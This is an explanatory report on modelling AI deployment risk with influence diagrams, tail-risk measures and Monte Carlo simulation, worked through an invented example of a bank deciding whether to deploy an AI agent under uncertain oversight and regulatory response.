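# Simulating AI deployment risk with influence diagrams and Monte Carlo methods: dependencies, compounding failures and the limits of the models

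## What an AI deployment risk model has to represent

An artificial intelligence (AI) deployment risk model is a quantitative description of what may go wrong when an organisation starts using an AI system, how probable each outcome is, and what it would cost. A company can use one to compare deployment with the alternatives, or to decide how much to spend on safeguards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the rise of this approach to the aerospace industry during the Apollo programme. The nuclear power and chemical manufacturing industries also adopted it.

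Analysts can draw a model of AI deployment risk as an influence diagram, a graph of decisions, uncertain quantities and values whose arrows show what depends on what, or what people know before they decide. They can then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random cases from the model and counts how often each outcome occurs. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) simulates a warehouse by splitting the workflow into stages, giving human pickers and AI-driven robots different performance distributions, and linking the stages by a chosen dependency relation. It then compares the resulting risks. Deciding what goes into the model, starting with what "risk" means, matters much more than the computing and is usually harder.

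### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

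Each scenario is a category of events (a "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), and the categories must be mutually exclusive so that no event appears on the list twice. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later added that the list should be complete, or at least include all the important scenarios, and that an analyst should begin by describing the scenario in which everything goes to plan. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar triplet for AI. It describes each scenario by how often a person or event triggers it, the probability that the rest of the sequence then follows, and the resulting harm.

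Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence, which is how people often define risk. Kaplan gives the example of a fire with a probability of 0.01% that would do $100,000 of damage, injure two people and embarrass the company. Multiplying the money by the probability gives $10, the same as for a one-in-ten chance of breaking something worth $100, though the two risks are plainly different. Adding up these products over all scenarios gives the expected loss. It is a useful average, but Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep the whole curve that gives, for every size of loss, the probability of losing at least that much.

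They also insisted that nobody can judge a risk on its own. A sensible person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and rejects even a small risk if another option offers the same benefits more safely. A deployment risk model therefore needs to include the system's benefits as well as what may go wrong.

### Measuring the worst cases

Decision-makers still want single numbers, and two measures from finance describe bad years better than an average does. Value at risk is the level that losses stay at or below with a stated probability, such as 95%. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) formally defines it, for a loss L and a level α, as the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

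If a company's loss over the coming year is zero with probability 0.90, $1m with probability 0.07 and $20m with probability 0.03, its expected loss is 0.07 × $1m + 0.03 × $20m = $0.67m. Its 95% value at risk is $1m, because the loss is at most $1m with probability 0.97 but zero with probability only 0.90. The worst 5% of cases are the 3% that cost $20m and another 2% that cost $1m, so the 95% expected shortfall is (0.03 × $20m + 0.02 × $1m) / 0.05 = $12.4m.

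If the rarest loss is instead $200m, the value at risk remains $1m but the expected shortfall rises to $120.4m. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that value at risk is the minimum loss in the worst cases, so it does not depend on how bad those cases get. They also warn that when losses take only a few values, averaging every loss at or above the value at risk can include too many cases. In the original example, the average of all losses of $1m or more is $6.7m, but those losses make up the worst 10% of cases, twice the 5% that expected shortfall is meant to cover here. The same problem arises in any deployment model with only a handful of possible losses.

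Value at risk also has a defect that matters to an organisation with several AI systems: the figure for the systems together can exceed the sum of their individual figures. Suppose two independent deployments each have a 4% chance of losing $10m. Each has a 95% value at risk of zero, since it loses nothing with probability 0.96. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 0.078, so the pair has a value at risk of $10m. Expected shortfall for a group of systems never exceeds the sum of their individual expected shortfalls. Here it is $8m for each system and about $10.3m for the pair. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, an international standard for the capital that banks hold against trading losses, reflects a shift to expected shortfall.

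### Chance and ignorance

Suppose an AI system mishandles 2% of the cases it receives. Nobody can tell in advance whether it will mishandle the next one. This is aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation that would remain even with full knowledge of the probabilities. If the developers do not know whether the rate is 2% or 5%, they face epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that further testing can reduce.

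Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty usually occur together. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give the example of wind on a building, which varies by chance and whose pattern engineers estimate from limited records. They also work through a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and whose load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The structure fails with probability 0.27% if those four numbers are exactly right. Any uncertainty about them makes the failure probability itself uncertain, and reporting a single figure hides this. Kaplan and Garrick handled the problem by putting a probability distribution over the frequency of each scenario, which turns their single risk curve into a family of curves.

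Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic depends partly on the analyst. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call it epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that a strict split harms many practical tasks, particularly with language models. The rough distinction still seems worth keeping for deployment decisions, because it separates uncertainty that testing can reduce from uncertainty the organisation has to accept. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outsiders often lack access to the models, and developers fit these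 systems to data instead of designing their internal logic part by part.

### Technical, organisational and regulatory uncertainty

A deployment also involves technical, organisational and regulatory uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about whether the system will fail. Organisational uncertainty is about whether the people around it oversee it well enough to notice a problem and stop it. Regulatory uncertainty is about whether authorities or courts will suspend the system or widen the company's liability.

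A technical failure, poor organisational conduct and a regulatory sanction can be closely linked, as they were at Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the immediate suspension of Cruise's driverless permits. One of its cars had dragged a pedestrian after a human driver hit her. Fortune (2024) reported that the law firm Quinn Emanuel found Cruise's approach to disclosure "passive, nontransparent". Staff had played regulators a video of the crash, sometimes over a faulty connection, without telling them that the car was dragging the woman. Estimating the three risks separately would have missed most of what made the case expensive.

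One company's failure can also restrict other companies. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in the streets of Wuhan, probably because of a system fault. According to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, the authorities suspended Baidu's service in the city and stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle licences to any company. Rivals whose cars had not failed could no longer add vehicles or enter new cities.

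A company's reaction can then enlarge the loss. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo halted freeway rides nationwide after a California regulator barred its cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Weaver's *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (2026) reports that two traffic incidents had prompted the regulator to act.

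### Why separate scores are not enough

Many organisations keep a risk register, a list that scores the likelihood and impact of each risk. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues describe, plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. A register is useful for comparing individual risks, but it doesn't show how often two of them occur together, which can matter a great deal.

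A shop answers its customers through a chatbot and a call centre. Over 100 weeks the chatbot broke down in 10, the call centre had more calls than it could take in 20, and both happened in 8. Taking these shares as probabilities, the marginal probability of a breakdown, meaning its probability taken alone whatever the call centre does, is 0.10. The marginal probability of an overload is 0.20. The joint probability, that of both in the same week, is 0.08. The conditional probability of an overload given a breakdown is the joint probability divided by the probability of a breakdown:

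P(overload given breakdown) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80

Two events are dependent if learning that one has occurred changes the probability of the other. Here, learning of a breakdown raises the probability of an overload from 0.20 to 0.80, presumably because customers who cannot reach the chatbot call instead. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, a quarter of the actual 0.08.

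The shop's register would contain the 0.10 and the 0.20. For two events with marginal probabilities p and q, the joint probability can lie anywhere between the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 and the smaller of p and q. For the shop that means anywhere from 0 to 0.10. Suppose that either problem alone costs $10,000 in a week, while both together cost $100,000 because customers have no way to get through. Writing j for the joint probability, the expected weekly loss is

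$10,000 × (0.10 − j) + $10,000 × (0.20 − j) + $100,000 × j = $3,000 + $80,000 × j

which runs from $3,000 to $11,000 for one and the same register. With the true j of 0.08 it is $9,400; an analyst who assumed independence would have reported $4,600. The gap in this average depends on the costs. If both problems together cost only $20,000, the sum of the two, the expected loss would be $3,000 whatever the value of j, and dependence would affect only how the losses bunch.

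A risk register can cover two risks occurring together with an extra line for "both", but ten yes-or-no risks have 1,024 combinations, too many to score by hand. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk also tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

### The bank example

A bank may have to decide whether to deploy an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that three US regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on such agents, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, and how they would shut them down. The regulators were still gathering information and had not yet prescribed what banks should do, so a bank that deploys an agent now cannot be sure whether its controls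 are adequate or how regulators will respond.

The numbers are invented. They describe no actual bank, and their only purpose is to let a reader check each step of a calculation.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that oversight is weak | 0.30 |
| Probability of a serious failure in the year, weak oversight | 0.20 |
| Probability of a serious failure in the year, strong oversight | 0.05 |
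| Probability of suspension after a failure, weak oversight | 0.60 |
| Probability of suspension after a failure, strong oversight | 0.20 |
| Probability of suspension without a failure | 0.02 |
| Loss from a failure alone | $10m |
| Loss from a suspension alone | $20m |
| Loss from both together | $60m |
| Earnings from deployment before losses | $3m |

Oversight, failure and suspension each have two states, which makes eight mutually exclusive scenarios. The table gives a marginal probability only for oversight. The probabilities of failure and suspension are conditional, and a register with one line for each risk would have no place for the 0.60. The costs are not additive either, because a failure and a suspension together cost twice the sum of the two alone.

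Can influence diagrams and Monte Carlo simulation represent dependencies like these, where weak oversight makes a failure more probable and also makes the regulator more likely to act on it? And which features of AI incidents make these methods fail? The bank example is easy in one respect, because its table gives every scenario and probability in advance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list even the relevant events for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Wisakanto and colleagues add that AI systems can create new paths to failure that standard diagrams of event sequences do not contain.

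## Influence diagrams and the dependencies they encode

According to Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy's *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute first used influence diagrams in 1973, in a project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to see whether the agency should put more resources into intelligence and what its information was worth. An analyst named Miller invented the way of drawing the diagrams, Ronald Howard named them, and Howard and James Matheson wrote the paper that later authors treat as the founding one. That paper, which a journal reprinted as *Influence Diagrams* (2005), begins with the complaint that mathematical descriptions communicate poorly with most people, who have no training in them.

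### What the nodes and arrows mean

An influence diagram has a decision node for each choice, a chance node for each uncertain quantity, and a value node for what the decision-maker gains or loses. Analysts usually draw them as rectangles, ovals and diamonds. The node at the tail of an arrow is a "parent" of the node at its head, and the meaning of the arrow depends on where it points:

- An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities of that quantity may depend on the parent.
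- An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker will know the state of the parent when choosing.
- An arrow into a value node means that the gain or loss is a function of the parent.

The arrows in an influence diagram must not form a loop, so an analyst who wants to model feedback needs separate nodes for successive periods. If there are several decisions, they come in a fixed order, and the decision-maker remembers all earlier choices and observations.

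A complete diagram has a table for each chance node, giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states, and a formula for each value node. Decision nodes have no probabilities because solving the diagram means finding the best choice for each one.

The bank's diagram has five nodes. Deploy is the decision node; Oversight, Failure and Suspension are chance nodes; and Profit is the value node. Oversight and Deploy each have arrows to Failure and Suspension, and Failure has an arrow to Suspension. Deploy's arrows are needed because an agent that the bank never switches on can cause neither a failure nor a suspension. Profit's three parents are Failure, Suspension and Deploy, which brings in the $3m of earnings. No arrow points to Deploy, because the bank chooses without knowing how good its oversight is.

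### Why a missing arrow is a strong claim

An arrow between two chance nodes allows the second quantity to depend on the first but doesn't require it, since the probabilities in the second node's table may turn out to be the same for every value of the first. Omitting the arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out any direct dependence, whatever numbers are entered later. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a stock, with arrows from yesterday's value to today's and from today's to tomorrow's. The analyst who draws no arrow from yesterday's value to tomorrow's is claiming that, once today's value is known, yesterday's provides no further information about tomorrow's.

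This is conditional independence. X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if, for someone who already knows Y, learning Z does not change the probabilities of X:

P(x | y, z) = P(x | y)

In *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, Smith (1989) made Howard and Matheson's results rigorous by treating the whole graph as a set of conditional independence statements from which others can be derived.

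The missing arrows are what allow an analyst to build a joint distribution out of small tables. By the chain rule of probability, the joint probability of several quantities is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. With conditional independence, each factor needs only the quantity's own parents. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, write the result, for chance quantities x₁ to xₙ and decisions D, as

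P(x₁, …, xₙ | D) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If the bank deploys, this becomes

P(oversight, failure, suspension) = P(oversight) × P(failure | oversight) × P(suspension | oversight, failure)

The reduction in the number of probabilities needed is small with three quantities but grows quickly as more are added. Ten yes-or-no risks have 1,024 possible combinations, but 35 probabilities are enough to describe them if no risk has more than two parents.

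Wrongly leaving out an arrow can be expensive. Shachter explains that for years the accepted model of bidding for contracts contained the hidden assumption that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. Capen, Clapp and Campbell discovered the mistake in 1971, after it had cost oil companies many millions of dollars in Gulf Coast leases. In the corrected diagram, an arrow runs from the unknown value to every company's bid, which shows that the winner has probably bid too much.

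The bank's diagram rests on some debatable assumptions of this kind. It has no arrow from Deploy to Oversight, so in the model, rolling out the agent cannot strain the staff who supervise it. It also has no arrow from Oversight to Profit, so a failure costs $10m however long it takes anyone to notice. A diagram of a real bank might well need both arrows.

Observing an effect can also make its independent causes dependent. Shachter describes a guest who starts sneezing at a friend's house. Before she sneezed, whether she had a cold was independent of whether she was allergic to cats. Now evidence for one is evidence against the other, so scratches on the furniture, which suggest a cat, make a cold less likely. Investigators of an AI incident reason the same way. A faulty model and bad input data may be independent problems, but once an agent has made a wrong payment, finding that the data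 were fine makes a faulty model more likely.

Experts sometimes reject an independence that a diagram implies. In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper from the 1980s, Henrion (2013) treats this as a sign that a node is missing. Henrion worked with a plant pathologist on a 30-node network for root disorders in apple trees. The pathologist first drew arrows from winter weather records to cold stress in the orchard and to reports of cold stress in the region, then decided that the orchard stress and the regional reports were still dependent even when the weather was known. Actual cold stress in the region, which nobody could observe directly, linked them. Adding a node for it solved the problem.

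### How other diagrams differ

A Bayesian network has only chance nodes. If the bank decides to deploy, its influence diagram becomes a Bayesian network of Oversight, Failure and Suspension. The bank can use this network to calculate the probability of a suspension, but not to choose between actions.

Fault trees and event trees come from engineering. A fault tree works backwards from a system failure to the component faults that would produce it, combined with "and" and "or". An event tree works forwards from one initial event, such as a wrong payment, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Shachter points out that fault trees need additions to capture common causes. For instance, two sensors in a security system may share a power supply, and an earthquake or fire could damage several parts at once. A Bayesian network or influence diagram can include the same "and" and "or"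 logic, with an arrow from the earthquake to each part it might damage.

A decision tree shows every sequence of choices and outcomes as a separate path. It is easy to follow, but the number of paths multiplies with each new quantity. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) describes the influence diagram as a replacement for awkward manipulations of such trees. Trees have an advantage when some combinations cannot occur, because they can leave those combinations out. In Bielza and colleagues' example of a power company choosing between two reactor designs, the decision tree has 21 scenarios, while an ordinary influence diagram expanded into a tree has 144. Impossible combinations also enlarge the bank's model slightly, since its tables need rows for failures of an agent that the bank never deployed.

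An informal causal map, the boxes and arrows that a team might draw on a whiteboard, has no probabilities, and a missing arrow may mean only that nobody thought of it, so the team cannot use the map for the calculations above. Causal influence diagrams of an AI agent's incentives use the same kinds of node as the bank's diagram, but the decision belongs to the AI agent, and researchers ask what the agent has an incentive to control or respond to. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds on these diagrams.

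### Solving the bank example

If the bank deploys, multiplying the three factors gives the probability of each of the eight scenarios.

| Oversight | Failure | Suspension | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | Yes | 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.0360 | $60m |
| Weak | Yes | No | 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.0240 | $10m |
| Weak | No | Yes | 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.0048 | $20m |
| Weak | No | No | 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.2352 | $0 |
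| Strong | Yes | Yes | 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0070 | $60m |
| Strong | Yes | No | 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0280 | $10m |
| Strong | No | Yes | 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0133 | $20m |
| Strong | No | No | 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.6517 | $0 |

Adding up the relevant rows gives a probability of failure of 0.095, a probability of suspension of 0.0611, and a probability of both of 0.043. A failure alone has probability 0.052 and a suspension alone 0.0181, so the expected loss is

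0.052 × $10m + 0.0181 × $20m + 0.043 × $60m = $3.46m

The agent earns $3m before losses, and the expected loss is $3.46m. Deploying it therefore loses the bank $0.46m on average, so the bank does better not to deploy. Three quarters of the expected loss comes from the 4.3% of years in which a failure and a suspension coincide.

Listing every scenario would be hopeless with thirty quantities. Shachter sets out a method that removes one node at a time. For a chance node that the decision-maker cannot observe, it takes an average. For a decision node, it picks the best option. Here the calculation starts with Suspension:

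- After a failure under weak oversight, the expected loss is 0.60 × $60m + 0.40 × $10m = $40m.
- After a failure under strong oversight, it is 0.20 × $60m + 0.80 × $10m = $20m.
- Without a failure, it is 0.02 × $20m = $0.4m.

Averaging over Failure gives 0.20 × $40m + 0.80 × $0.4m = $8.32m if oversight is weak, and 0.05 × $20m + 0.95 × $0.4m = $1.38m if it is strong. Averaging over Oversight then gives 0.30 × $8.32m + 0.70 × $1.38m, which is again $3.46m. Only the Deploy decision remains, and the bank chooses between an expected loss of $0.46m and zero.

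The average is a poor guide to a typical year, because with probability 0.887 nothing goes wrong and the bank earns its $3m. The 95% value at risk is $20m, and the 95% expected shortfall is (0.043 × $60m + 0.007 × $20m) / 0.05 = $54.4m. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023) notes that an influence diagram can have conditional value at risk, another name for expected shortfall, as its objective instead of expected utility, which would suit a bank that cares mainly about its worst years.

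The advice not to deploy is also fragile. It would reverse if the probability of weak oversight were below about 0.23 instead of 0.30. Henrion shows that an error in one probability shrinks as it passes along a chain of uncertain links. Here, lowering the probability of weak oversight by 0.07 lowers the probability of failure by only 0.07 × (0.20 − 0.05), or about 0.01. A change that small matters little for predicting failures, but it can change the bank's decision because a failure can cost $60m and the two options are close in value.

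### The value of finding out first

The bank could check its oversight before choosing. This adds an arrow from Oversight to Deploy in the diagram, and the calculation now picks the best option for each state of Oversight before averaging over those states. If oversight is weak, deploying would lose $8.32m − $3m = $5.32m on average, so the bank does not deploy and gets zero. If oversight is strong, the bank deploys and gains $3m − $1.38m = $1.62m. The bank puts the probability of strong oversight at 0.70, so its expected gain is 0.70 × $1.62m = $1.13m.

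Without the check it would not deploy and would get nothing. The information is therefore worth about $1.13m, the difference in value between the two diagrams. Shachter calls this the value of clairvoyance and treats it as an upper limit on what anyone should pay for imperfect information. It is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what she learns.

Information has value only if it might change the decision. *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* calls this "materiality" and uses "responsiveness" for whether a decision affects another quantity. For the bank, Oversight is material to Deploy but not responsive to it.

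A real audit would sometimes be wrong. Suppose it reports the true state of oversight 80% of the time. The diagram then needs a new chance node, Audit, with an arrow from Oversight and an arrow to Deploy. The bank knows how probable each report is given the state of oversight, but to choose well it needs the probability of weak oversight given the report, so the calculation has to reverse an arrow using Bayes' theorem. After a report of strong oversight, the probability that it is really weak is

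(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.097

and deploying gains about $0.95m on average. After a report of weak oversight the probability is 0.63, and the bank should stay out. Since the audit gives a favourable report with probability 0.62, it is worth about $0.59m, roughly half as much as perfect information. An audit that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a favourable report would leave deployment unprofitable.

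A missing arrow can also distort the value of information. Suppose the analyst had left out the arrow from Oversight to Suspension and used a single probability of suspension after a failure, 0.043 / 0.095 = 0.45. The expected loss would still be $3.46m, so it would not reveal the error. But the expected losses under weak and strong oversight would move closer together, to $6.85m and $2.01m, and the value of learning the state of oversight would drop to $0.69m. The bank might then turn down a $1m audit that was worth buying.

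### Tables that grow too large

Each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a node's probability table. An agent failure with ten possible causes needs 1,024 rows, and no expert can fill those in sensibly. The usual shortcut is the noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself, with some probability pᵢ, and that whether one cause succeeds has nothing to do with which others are present. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

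P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where the product runs over the causes present. Ten causes need ten numbers, plus one if the analyst adds a base rate for causes that the model does not list.

Henrion compared the noisy-OR shortcut with full tables from the apple-tree expert, and it matched them closely. The expert gave a 0.1 probability of late-season growth with none of the listed causes, 0.6 with a warm autumn alone and 0.8 with late pruning alone. From these numbers, noisy-OR gives 0.91 for both together, and the expert had said 0.9. For another symptom, a version with 5 numbers replaced a table of 18, and its largest error was 0.15.

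*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013), which dates from the 1990s, generalised noisy-OR for a medical network of 448 nodes and 908 arrows. Many of the nodes had four levels, from absent to severe. The generalised version sets the effect to the highest level that any cause produces. With it, a four-level node with five four-level parents needs 60 probabilities, instead of the 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 in a full table. The researchers had to assess a little over 560 probabilities for the whole network.

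Noisy-OR fails where causes reinforce each other, as they do in the bank's case. If the agent has not failed, the probability that the regulator suspends it is 0.02 whether oversight is weak or strong. If the agent fails under strong oversight, the probability is 0.20. From these numbers, noisy-OR would also give 0.20 for a failure under weak oversight, when the true figure is 0.60. The expected loss would then be $2.26m, and the bank would deploy expecting to gain $0.74m a year. Noisy-OR seems reasonable for separate technical faults, but it is a poor choice for factors like negligence, which matter mainly because they worsen the consequences of other events.

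Large diagrams can still be worth building. Bielza and colleagues describe a model of jaundice treatment for newborns at a Madrid hospital. Its first version had twelve successive decisions and was intractable, so the modellers grouped treatments and cut the decisions to five. The work of building the model, more than its calculations, led the doctors to understand the problem better and drastically reduce the number of aggressive treatments.

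### A regulator who reacts

In the bank's diagram, suspension is a matter of chance. Shachter treats other people's choices the same way. If a clinic is deciding whether to offer a screening test, the patient's later treatment is an uncertainty for the clinic because someone else decides it. This works as long as the other party's behaviour does not change while the decision-maker considers the options.

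A regulator may change its policy in response to what banks do. With the other numbers unchanged, deployment pays on average if the probability of suspension after a failure under weak oversight is below about 0.45. A regulator who wants to deter careless deployments therefore has a reason to keep the probability above that level and to announce this. If banks respond by improving their oversight, the regulator may be able to become less strict. The 0.60 in the table would then depend partly on what banks do, so an analyst could not estimate it from past cases and hold it fixed.

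Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, model several decision-makers by giving each its own decision and value nodes in a shared graph. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of decision rules in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Once the analyst fixes one party's rule, that party's decision becomes an ordinary chance node. The bank's diagram is therefore the special case in which the regulator's rule is already fixed.

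Their main example is a quarrel between neighbours. Alice may poison a tree that blocks her view, and Bob may call a tree doctor if he sees that the tree is sick. Alice has to predict how Bob will decide, but Bob can ignore how Alice decides because he only needs to know the tree's health, which he can see. A regulator who can inspect a failed agent and the bank's controls is in much the same position as Bob. A regulator who sees only that a bank has deployed an agent also needs to know how the bank decides. If banks audit themselves first and deploy only after a good report, deployment is itself evidence of strong oversight, but the regulator has to know the banks' rule to interpret it that way.

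Such models are hard to use because the analyst needs to know what the regulator values and there may be many equilibria. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) adapts standard ways of discarding the less rational equilibria, but these do not assign probabilities to those that remain. For a single bank with a single agent, it is probably better to keep suspension as a chance node and repeat the calculation under several possible rules. The full game is more useful to a regulator writing a rule that many banks will adapt to.

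### Arrows that record only association

An arrow between chance nodes means that one quantity helps to predict another. The first need not cause the second, although the word "influence" suggests that it does. Howard later switched to the term "relevance", according to a book appendix titled *Influence Diagrams*.

Shachter illustrates the difference with a fuel tank, a fuel gauge and a mission that needs a full tank. In one diagram the tank has arrows to the gauge and the mission. In another the gauge has an arrow to the tank, and the tank has an arrow to the mission. Both diagrams fit the same probabilities, but reading the second as causal would wrongly imply that moving the gauge's needle changes the amount of fuel in the tank.

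One variable can also affect another without an arrow between them. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The probability of winning is one half whether the player calls heads or tails, so the diagram needs no arrow from the call to the win, even though the call helps determine whether the player wins each toss. They still consider ordinary influence diagrams adequate for making decisions under uncertainty. The diagram must correctly represent the effects of the options the decision-maker actually has, which becomes a problem when someone adds a new option to an old diagram.

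The bank might decide to improve its oversight instead of just checking it. Suppose that the failure probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 come from a comparison of many banks, and that those with weak oversight fail more often only because they also tend to have old computer systems. This makes no difference to an audit, since weak oversight still predicts failure. But if a bank with weak oversight hires more supervisors, its probability of failure stays at 0.20 and only the regulator's response improves. Its expected loss falls from $8.32m to 0.20 × $20m + 0.80 × $0.4m = $4.32m, rather than to $1.38m. A bank that treated the arrow from Oversight to Failure as causal would hire the supervisors and deploy the agent, expecting to gain $1.62m, but would lose $1.32m on average, before paying the supervisors.

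## Monte Carlo simulation and its numerical limits

Listing all eight scenarios gave the bank's expected loss exactly. Monte Carlo simulation estimates the same figure by generating imaginary years from the diagram and averaging what they cost. Henrion's *Propagating Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks by Probabilistic Logic Sampling* introduced a simple way to do this for Bayesian networks and influence diagrams:

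1. Pick a value at random for each node that has no parents, using its probabilities.
2. Pick a value for each child, using the row of its table that matches the values its parents have just received. Continue until every chance node has a value.
3. Calculate the loss.
4. Repeat many times.
5. Summarise the runs. The share in which an event occurs estimates its probability, the average loss estimates the expected loss, and sorting the losses gives the value at risk and expected shortfall.

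The computer picks each value by drawing a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the first number for the bank is 0.21. This is below 0.30, so oversight is weak. With weak oversight, the agent fails with probability 0.20, and the next number is 0.13, so it fails. The regulator then suspends it with probability 0.60, but the third number is 0.74, so the agent is not suspended. The bank loses $10m, earns $3m, and ends the year $7m down.

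If the first number had been 0.58, oversight would have been strong and the agent's failure probability would have been 0.05. The same 0.13 would have been above that, so the agent would have worked. Choosing the row accounts for the dependence, with no other step needed from the analyst.

The analyst simulates each option for Deploy separately. If the bank audits itself first, she also has to choose a rule in advance, such as "deploy only after a favourable report". Simulation estimates how well a given rule performs, so she has to compare several to find the best one.

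Analytica, a program from a company Henrion co-founded, combines influence diagrams with Monte Carlo simulation. The user draws the diagram and gives each node a distribution or a formula, and the program runs the simulation.

### When exact calculation is impractical

Simulation is a poor choice for the bank as described, because a few multiplications give the exact answer. It becomes useful if a failure can cost any amount instead of exactly $10m, because there is then no finite list of scenarios to add up, and the distribution of total losses may have no convenient formula.

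Size is another reason. The 1980s paper *Stochastic Simulation of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Chin and Cooper, 2013) explains that the known exact algorithms can take exponentially longer as a network grows if its nodes are connected by more than one route. In the bank's network, Oversight already affects Suspension both directly and through Failure. *A Randomized Approximation Analysis of Logic Sampling* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) adds that exact calculation almost certainly requires exponential time in the worst case. Many large networks are much easier than the worst case because they have few arrows.

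By contrast, the error of a simulation depends on the number of runs and on how widely the results vary. It does not depend directly on the number of nodes, as Biondini (2015) explains in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*. Simulation can also easily account for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, because the analyst can draw them at random like any other uncertain quantity.

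### Sampling error

Let I equal 1 in a run where some event occurs and 0 in a run where it does not. If the event has probability p, the average of I is p. Since I² = I, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the standard error of the estimated probability is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

A failure and a suspension coincide with probability 0.043. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.002, and 95% of simulations will give an estimate within about 0.004 of that probability. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

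The standard error of an average loss is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the loss in a single run. For the bank, s is about $12.5m, far more than the expected loss of $3.46m, because most years cost nothing and a few cost $60m. Analytica's *Selecting the Sample Size* gives 1,000 runs as the program's default. With that many runs, the standard error would be $0.39m and the true expected result of deploying is a loss of $0.46m, so about one simulation in eight would wrongly show a profit. Roughly another one in eight would put the 95% value at risk at $60m instead of $20m, because slightly too many of its runs included both a failure and a suspension. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to $0.12m and simulations almost never show a profit.

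The guide recommends using more than about (4s/w)² runs to get a 95% interval for the mean loss no wider than w, where s is the standard deviation of the simulated losses. The bank would need about 10,000 runs for an interval $0.5m wide. The guide suggests estimating s from a small first simulation of perhaps ten runs, but this is bad advice when losses are rare. Ten simulated years have a 30% chance (0.887¹⁰) of containing no loss. The estimate of s would then be zero, and the formula would give zero as the number of runs needed.

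The guide also says that repeating a simulation to see whether the results agree is usually unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) recommends repeating it with separate sequences of random numbers, using more runs than seem necessary, and checking the tails as well as the average. For losses like the bank's, the agency's advice seems safer. If losses have fat tails, averages can converge much more slowly still.

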